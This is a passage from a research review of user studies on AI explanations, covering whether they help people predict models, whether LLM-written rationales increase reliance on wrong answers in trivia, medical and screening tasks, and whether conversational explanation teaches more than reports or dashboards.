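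The two models separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time, while the models were right nearly 90% of the time, so participants couldn't predict the models well by judging the reviews themselves. One model was linear, giving each word a fixed weight, and the other was a neural network based on the language model BERT. For each review, participants guessed the model's prediction and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in that prediction, without changing what the review said about the hotel. They worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with a test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. Explanations appeared only during training. The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25, and for each model one group received no explanations.

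No explanation significantly improved people's guesses:

| Model and explanation | Guessed the model's prediction | Test reviews on which edits flipped the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: none | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear: word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT: none | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT: integrated gradients (another attribution method) | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT: word weights from an imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
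| BERT: the same weights plus lists of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

For the last two rows, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and used its word weights to list the 20 words most strongly associated with each label. People who had studied these lists flipped BERT's prediction on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations, but they were no better at guessing what BERT would predict. They had learned which words push the model toward a label, but guessing its prediction also requires judging how all the words in a review add up.

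Everyone in Arora and colleagues' study could edit the reviews, including the groups without explanations, so the study compared different explanations but didn't test whether experimenting with a model helps people predict it. The low scores are still discouraging, since the average participant saw the model's predictions for about 225 versions of the reviews and did only slightly better than a coin toss. However, the researchers averaged the guesses over the whole session, including those from before participants had learned anything, so people may have been somewhat better at the end.

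### Predicting the model and stating its rule

All these experiments used explanations as the methods produced them, errors included. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled the errors. They generated jagged curves and hid a small peak or valley in each one. A peak put the curve in class A, and a valley put it in class B. The rest of the curve contained random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the one that determined the class was hard to find by eye. A coloured band, made to look like a feature attribution, showed which part of the curve the supposed AI had used. The researchers used no real AI, so they knew the rule exactly and participants had no prior knowledge to fall back on.

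The study divided 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree into four groups of about 50. The band overlapped with the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 curves with feedback and then of another 20 without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who stated the rule correctly |
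|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

People predicted clearly less accurately when the coloured band was 70% or 55% accurate than when it was 100% accurate, and 70% and 55% did not differ meaningfully. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold below which an explanation no longer supports prediction. But every group saw a coloured band, so we can't tell whether the less accurate bands were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

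Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% accurate, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all. An average effect of ten points could therefore mean that everyone improved a little or that a few people improved a lot.

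Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Of the 23 who saw fully correct explanations and predicted well (at least 16 of 20 correct), only 12 stated the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. These 11 were unlikely to be just lucky, since someone guessing would do that well only about six times in a thousand. They may have learned to respond to the shape under the coloured band without being able to describe it, as an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Stating the rule but predicting poorly was rarer, since 12 of the 14 people who stated it correctly also predicted well. At 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who stated the rule predicted well.

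This small experiment illustrates the distinction between functional and structural understanding. The loan applicant may be able to predict the bank model's decisions even if she gives a poor answer when a chatbot asks her to explain the model. Researchers who test conversations with only a forward test, or only a request for the rule, may therefore miss what people have learned.

Self-ratings were a poor measure of either ability, especially for people who had misunderstood the AI. In the 70% and 55% groups, where accuracy was close to guessing, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct explanations. Ratings were related to accuracy only in that last group, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43, and mainly among people who predicted well.

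### Does predicting the model matter for real decisions?

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to predict a model's output. A loan officer, for example, sees the model's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that prediction is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decision researchers care about, and that results on the prediction task may not carry over to that decision.

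Two experiments used the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI classified whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions with either four photographs of plates it had classified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

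| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but when people made their own decisions, they overcame the AI's errors significantly more often with the similar plates. Their preferences didn't reliably indicate which explanation helped more. People who predicted the AI trusted it more with the similar plates, but those who made real decisions trusted it more with the ingredient lists, even though the lists left them more exposed to its errors. They also rated their understanding about the same with both kinds of explanation.

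Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is mental effort, because predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making decisions may have been quicker to skip them. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk may have forced them to pay attention too. If so, having to put questions into words in a chat might have a similar effect, though 11 people are too few to establish this.

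The experiment is stronger evidence against its own prediction task than against prediction tests in general. For each plate they judged, participants saw the true fat content and an explanation. Someone who ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI on 75% of the plates, while participants matched it on only 64%. Hase and Bansal had designed their protocol to prevent this problem. A balanced test on new plates might or might not have revealed the difference between the two explanations.

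Baer and colleagues accept that success in a prediction test doesn't guarantee better decisions, but argue that helping people predict a model is a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't do this in a controlled setting, where people have nothing else to rely on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

This is a good reply when the claim is that people understand the model, but it is too strong if applied to every way an explanation can help. Arora and colleagues' participants learned to manipulate BERT without getting better at predicting it. In the food experiment, the AI mistook a plate of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its four "similar" photographs showed fries. A person who compares the pictures can see that the AI is wrong about this plate and still be unable to predict what it will do with the next one.

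## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

A wrong answer can come with a good-sounding explanation, which may lead people to accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned. Designers often hope that the explanation will instead be visibly bad, as when the AI in the food experiment matched churros with photographs of fries, and that people will then reject both. To study these effects, researchers measure reliance, which is how far people's decisions follow a model's output. In most of the recent experiments, people read a one-paragraph explanation from a language model once and can't reply to it.

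### Why agreement alone is misleading

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the model's. If people also answer once before they see the model's output, researchers can measure switching, which is how often a person who disagreed at first changes to the model's answer. Neither measure takes account of who was right, so researchers also use two narrower ones:

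- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person was wrong at first and the model was right, how often the person adopts the model's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person was right at first and the model was wrong, how often the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose a loan officer judges whether each of 100 applicants will repay. The officer alone is right about 70 of them, and so is the model, but they make different mistakes. Both are right about 50 applicants and both are wrong about 10. Of the 40 on whom they disagree, each is right about 20. The officer then sees the model's answers and can switch. Here are the results without an explanation and with two invented ones:

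| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Switching | 14 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Relative self-reliance | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right final answers | 76 | 84 | 68 |

The officer agrees with the AI and switches answers equally often with both explanations. With explanation A, the eight additional switches all correct the officer's mistakes. With explanation B, they all replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the officer does worse than with no help. A finding that explanations "increased reliance" could describe either result.

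Many experiments show participants the model's answer before they give their own, so the two narrower measures can't be calculated. Researchers then report agreement separately for right and wrong outputs, and treat agreement with wrong ones as overreliance. This includes people who would have made the same mistake on their own, so the change in agreement when an explanation is added matters more than the level of agreement.

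### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional language model. Half of the responses were right, half included an explanation, and half included three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations and never learned which answers were right.

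| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Right final answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, explanations helped slightly on balance, because agreement rose by 11.0 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With sources, they did slight harm, because agreement rose by 6.5 points when Theta was right and by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The difference between these two results could easily be due to chance.

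When answers were given on their own, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. The wrong answers probably seemed more plausible, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Much of the agreement with wrong answers therefore reflects what people already believed.

Explanations also raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong. Without sources, average confidence in the final answer was 4.92 on a seven-point scale when the wrong answer had no explanation and 5.47 when it had one. Participants could also write a follow-up question, although they would not see a reply. They did so for 65.3% of the wrong answers without an explanation but only 27.6% of those with one. This is a bad sign for conversational explanations, because someone satisfied with the first explanation may never ask the question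 that would expose the mistake.

When answers came with explanations, participants rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). The experiment's design made this likely, because Kim and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They report that these explanations resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

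Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation. Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In the one about Brazil, the model answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other explained wrong answers. The contradictions affected only three questions, though, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt for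 other reasons.

Kim and colleagues' participants were lay people answering trivia for a fixed fee. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew more about the subject and whose pay depended on their accuracy. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible medications, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions alone. Half of the students saw GPT-4o's reasons along with its recommendation.

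The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, so the overall effect was a gain of about 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9). Despite this gain, the explanations made the students worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what a human reviewer is there to do.

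Khanna and colleagues also varied whether students saw a single recommendation or the top two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered performance by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points without them. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation made students falsely certain despite the stated probabilities.

They think this happens because a language model writes its reasons from the same information as its answer, so the reasons for a wrong answer can read just as well as those for a right one. Human speakers often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, so listeners are used to taking fluency as a sign of reliability. Khanna and colleagues calculated the AI accuracy implied by how far the students moved their points. With explanations, the students acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right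 and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73.4%.

Explanations did the most harm to the more competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves. These students gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, which left them slightly worse off overall. These subgroup figures are less certain than the main result, but they suggest that persuasive explanations can do the most harm to people with good judgement and little confidence.

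In another experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions had some ability to tell right ones from wrong ones, since they followed the right ones more often. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not improve average accuracy.

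### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's explanations with older kinds by asking 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or a paragraph of reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the AI's help, and the AI was right on ten of them. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures from the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

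Change in lay people's accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right (10 photographs) | AI wrong (2 photographs) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Paragraph from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. The paragraph had the best overall result because the AI was right about five photographs in six. Compared with a bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other AIs, the paragraph would do more harm than good with any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. However,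 the additional harm was only just statistically significant, and each person saw only two wrong predictions.

GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI had classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma. A lay reader may be able to see it in the photograph but cannot judge whether the mole is asymmetrical enough to matter.

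Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

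That is plausible, but the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without help, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues have better evidence from medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

The study also classified people as "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. The deferential lay people had been less accurate without the AI (65.8%, versus 72.5% for the others), which Xu and colleagues take to mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But someone who ignored the AI and knew little about skin could also count as deferential by getting those cases wrong. The label therefore partly measures lack of skill, which makes its link with low unaided accuracy less surprising.

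The physicians' resistance may also depend on forming their own opinion first. The share of deferential physicians was 19.0 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI's suggestion and GPT-4V's paragraph before making their own diagnosis than when they made their diagnosis first.

### Judgements without an answer key

Many decisions that people now make with AI have no correct answer, unlike labelling a photograph of a mole. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social ventures. In the first round of a global health competition, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

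When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationales affected experts as much as non-experts. They made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or failing it on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from these 228 evaluators. Rationales made people follow the AI's advice more often but did not improve their decisions compared with bare recommendations. Both groups with AI still did better than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the study, in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who saw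 rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through.

Both later analyses found that adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions, but the evidence that rationales did harm is less settled. A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is also just one that the panel disagreed with, and the panel's verdict is an opinion, since nobody knows yet which of the ventures will succeed.

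### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's explanations did not help people with one kind of problem but helped a lot with another. The first kind was RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

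In a second experiment with such puzzles, 100 people worked in five groups, and the AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues measured "error recovery", the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person replaced with the correct one. This is stricter than measuring how often people rejected the AI's wrong answers, because a person can reject one wrong option and choose another. People who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option.

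An earlier version of the paper, by Cohen, Feng and Bloch, called this a "Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that explanations made people substantially less able to recover from errors. The revised version is more cautious because the differences in recovery between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also got advice from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations, and a specialised program supplied the probabilities, so the groups may have faced different mistakes.

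The other kind of problem came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked people to reason about a short argument. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
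| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, ChatGPT's explanations led people to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Only the group that saw these explanations exceeded the AI's accuracy of 60%, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large.

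The human explanations may have helped less because of how they were written. They came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which condensed explanations from a test-preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct answers, so the paper added arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone. Readers would have had few clues to tell the correct explanations from the wrong ones. ChatGPT's explanations of its own mistakes may have contained more visible flaws, though Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

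Specialists can benefit too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles.) However, only 34 dermatologists improved when explanations were added, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

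The best direct evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people overrely on AI by choice, not because of an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort and benefits of copying the AI's answer, checking it, or doing the task alone. For instance, they rarely let software send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking easier. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question, for example, took about as much effort as answering the question.

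Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, as in earlier research. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last study, explanations were worth more money to people when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

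Mazes suit this theory unusually well because a person shown a proposed route only has to see whether it runs into a wall, whereas checking a bare claim about which exit is correct requires solving the maze. Few explanations of a loan decision or a diagnosis make the answer so easy to check.

### When an explanation makes an error cheaper to detect

Simple arithmetic shows how explanations could reduce overreliance in one experiment and increase it in another. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 to the loan officer, the model is wrong 30% of the time, and a careful check reveals two thirds of its errors. Each check then gains the officer an average of 0.3 × 2/3 × $1, or 20 cents. If the officer would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort of a check, it makes sense to accept the model's answers unchecked. If an explanation makes checking so much easier that the officer would pay only 10 cents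 to avoid it, checking becomes worthwhile.

But the same explanation may also convince the officer that the model is wrong only 10% of the time. The expected gain from a check then falls to less than 7 cents, and the officer goes back to accepting the answers unchecked. An explanation can therefore make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary, and whether people check depends on which effect is larger. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study, who treated the AI as more accurate than it was, show the second effect.

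Most of the results fit this account. Someone answering an LSAT question has the argument on the page and can compare ChatGPT's reasoning with it line by line. A verbal explanation of a pattern of shapes may help less, because the reader still has to work through the panels to check it. In the screening experiment, rationales increased compliance only for subjective criteria, where no fact in the proposal could settle the matter. Screeners whose mouse clicks suggested more engagement with GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection were also more likely to overrule the model, particularly when they had a rationale to examine.

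How hard an explanation is to check also depends on what the reader knows. Seeing similar photographs helped people overcome the AI's mistakes about food but made lay people more likely to accept its mistakes about moles. Almost anyone can tell churros from fries, but judging whether two moles are alike in the ways that matter usually takes training. Dermatologists have that training, which may be why specialists gained from explanations in the melanoma study.

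Other findings fit the theory less well. Noticing that 213 million is not two thirds of 430 million takes a few seconds, yet most of Kim and colleagues' participants accepted the answer. The theory can explain this result, because their fixed fee gave them little reason to make even that effort. The results of *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were, are harder to explain. Arguments from a language model for or against an answer shifted these ratings, although people could have judged the answers from everyday knowledge with almost no effort.

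The idea that people skip checking when it takes too much effort also risks fitting any result, because whenever an explanation fails to reduce overreliance, one can say afterwards that checking it must have been too much work. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this by setting the difficulty of the mazes and explanations in advance, but nobody did so for the comparisons between food and moles or between shapes and legal arguments. A fairer test would first measure how long people take to find a known error with and without the explanation, then see whether those times predict overreliance in a separate group.

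Designers can also try to make people think before accepting an answer, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that such "cognitive forcing" has made people reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Accepting an answer and understanding the model

People's reliance on a model shows whether they accept its predictions, and it can be high or low however well they understand the model. A lay person in the skin experiment who copied every prediction would have been right about 83.3% of the photographs, while the participants averaged 75.8% with the AI's help. Copying would have been sensible for someone who knew only the AI's track record, but that person would have accepted both wrong predictions without knowing in advance which they were. Participants in He and colleagues' loan experiment would also have done better by copying the model.

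People can also reject a wrong answer without knowing anything about the model. A physician who overrules a diagnosis may be relying only on knowledge of skin disease, and a participant in Kim and colleagues' study could catch a mistake by opening a link. But someone who understands the model well may still accept an error because checking it would take too long.

Many of the explanations in these experiments could not have taught people much about the model. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the reasons given for why an answer is correct, whether or not those reasons relate to how the language model produced it.

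## Does a conversation teach people more about a model than a page or dashboard does?

A conversation lets people ask about the parts of an AI's explanation that they doubt or don't follow, so it might teach them more about the model than a single paragraph would. Several research groups have tested this by comparing conversations with a page, a full report or a dashboard (a screen of charts and controls that users click through).

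### Looking up an answer and knowing it

TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system for conversations about models that work on tables of data, such as loan applications. It translates a typed question into a command, runs the command on the model and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. Slack and colleagues write that most of its users preferred it and performed better with it, but Mindlin and colleagues write that its evaluation did not rigorously test whether users understood the model better. Both could be right, because a tool can help people answer questions about a model by making the answers easy to find, yet leave them knowing no more about the model once they close it.

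*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues) extended TalkToModel to models that work on text, such as one that detects offensive tweets. Six people, four of them co-authors of the paper, each predicted the models' outputs for nine texts. They saw explanations for each text one at a time, in random order, and after each explanation they could predict the output or go on to the next. They were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, and needed about four turns.

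Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict a model more reliably from a dialogue than from one-off explanations, but their study had no comparison group that received only one explanation. Participants could also see the explanations for a text while they predicted the model's answer for it. One sample explanation contains the phrase "multiple instances of insults related to body shaming", which makes the model's label for the tweet easy to guess.

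In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) also let people consult the tools while answering questions. Their model predicted heart disease from 13 facts about a patient. People with healthcare backgrounds used both a chat and a dashboard, which offered the same SHAP scores, counterfactuals and "what if" tests. They recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers suggested they had used AI improperly or otherwise cheated to get the gift card.

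With either tool, all five remaining participants could find the model's prediction for a given patient and check the effect of changing one feature. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across patients overall, because the dashboard showed both rankings side by side and they picked the wrong one. Participants rated the chat higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, by a median of two points on a five-point scale, but they did not trust it more.

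Five people are too few to establish any of this, and nobody had to predict anything without the tools. The higher ratings of understanding may only reflect how easily people found the answers. Even a loan officer who always has the chat window open needs some knowledge of the model to suspect that something is wrong with a decision and ask about it.

### Asking questions instead of rereading

Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing knowledge in an experiment with three image classifiers, which were right 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of the time. Students and staff at a university in Singapore had to pick the best classifier from explanations of the classifiers' labels for five images. The explanations came from LIME, which outlines the important regions of an image, or from Grad-CAM, which shades them as a heatmap.

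Half the participants then discussed an explanation of a different image with the hidden human expert. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the explanation on their own. Everyone then retook the first test, on which guessing would score 33%.

| Explanation and group | Right choices before | Right choices after | Self-rating before (1 to 7) | Self-rating after |
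|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

The reading group rules out practice and time as causes of the improvement, but not extra information, because the expert could tell people things that were not on the page. Of the 397 questions people asked, 271 were about basic concepts in machine learning, basic facts about explanation methods or how those methods work. A longer page could have answered many of them.

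However, an expert writing that page might not have known what to include. Several participants thought that a heatmap showed actual heat and that the classifier recognised animals by their temperature. One wondered how it could do this from a photograph, "since the animal isn't generating heat". Others confused the explanation method with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that they often failed to anticipate what people would ask. Once somebody has asked about the heat, a sentence added to the page could prevent the same mistake for later readers. Conversations may therefore be valuable partly because they reveal what a page leaves out.

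The test also has a limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. They wanted to know whether people could use explanations that contain useful information, so they picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, such as a heatmap that covers a cat's head and body instead of the background. As a result, someone who always picks the most sensible-looking explanation will do well without being able to predict a single label. Outside the experiment, that habit could mislead people, since a classifier may use the right part of one image and still mislabel the next.

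People's ratings of their own understanding followed a different pattern from their scores. Before the conversations, people with Grad-CAM chose correctly more than twice as often as people with LIME, yet both groups rated their understanding at about 4 out of 7. The conversations raised both groups' ratings by almost 1.3 points. People with LIME then rated their understanding at 5.30, although they still chose wrongly almost half the time. They had learned something, so some increase was justified, but ratings and scores use different scales, so comparing them can't show how much.

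Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a chatbot in place of the expert. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images and text, and trained it further on conversations it had generated itself, after a filter had removed replies that looked false. Twenty people talked with the trained chatbot, twenty with the original LLaVA-1.5, and twenty read the explanation alone for 15 minutes. Here are the averages across four explanation methods:

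| Group | Right choices before | Right choices after | Self-rating before (1 to 7) | Self-rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

So the benefit does not require a human expert, and a good current model would probably explain much better than LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. The weaker chatbot produced less than two fifths of the trained chatbot's gain in right choices but more than three fifths of its gain in self-ratings. With groups this small, that could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if a poor explainer could raise people's confidence more easily than their knowledge.

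### Choosing what to see

Mindlin and colleagues gave two groups access to the same information about a random forest that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group got a report containing all the explanations. The other clicked questions on a fixed list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and read the answers in a chat window. Participants didn't type their own questions, so the experiment tested the effect of choosing questions, not of wording them.

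Participants first predicted the model's output for several people without any help. In the learning phase, they guessed the output for a person, saw the model's answer, explored the explanations and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they repeated the first test without explanations. This is a better test of understanding than answering with the explanations available, because participants had to rely on what they had learned.

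The groups started at about the same level, but in the final test, people who had used the chat predicted the model's output better than people who had read the report (p = 0.004). They did not rate their understanding significantly higher or feel significantly more confident in their predictions. The groups also did not differ significantly on the altered examples during the learning phase, perhaps because these were so similar to the person whose prediction had just been explained that either format was enough. The researchers adjusted the final scores for question difficulty, so the advantage doesn't translate directly into a number of extra correct predictions.

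The result depends on a strict selection of participants. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107. They dropped people who did not finish, rushed through or failed attention checks, which is routine. But they also dropped anyone who cited "Work Life Balance", an attribute they had filled with random values, to justify a final prediction. The explanations always ranked it as least important, so the researchers treated a mention of it as a sign of inattention. But believing that the model uses an irrelevant attribute is also a misunderstanding of the model, which is what the experiment was supposed to measure. The exclusions probably removed similar numbers from each group, since 54 and 53 people remained, but the finding applies only to people who did not make this mistake.

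The researchers also compared the 15 chat users who had improved most with the 15 who had improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, especially about what happens when a single attribute changes, and they typically began by asking which attributes mattered most. Those who improved least often skipped this overview and stopped sooner. Keen participants probably both ask more and learn more, so this doesn't show that the order of questions made the difference. Both groups rated the questions about changing a single attribute as the least useful, even though those who improved most had relied on them heavily. Users may be poor judges of which parts of a conversation teach them something.

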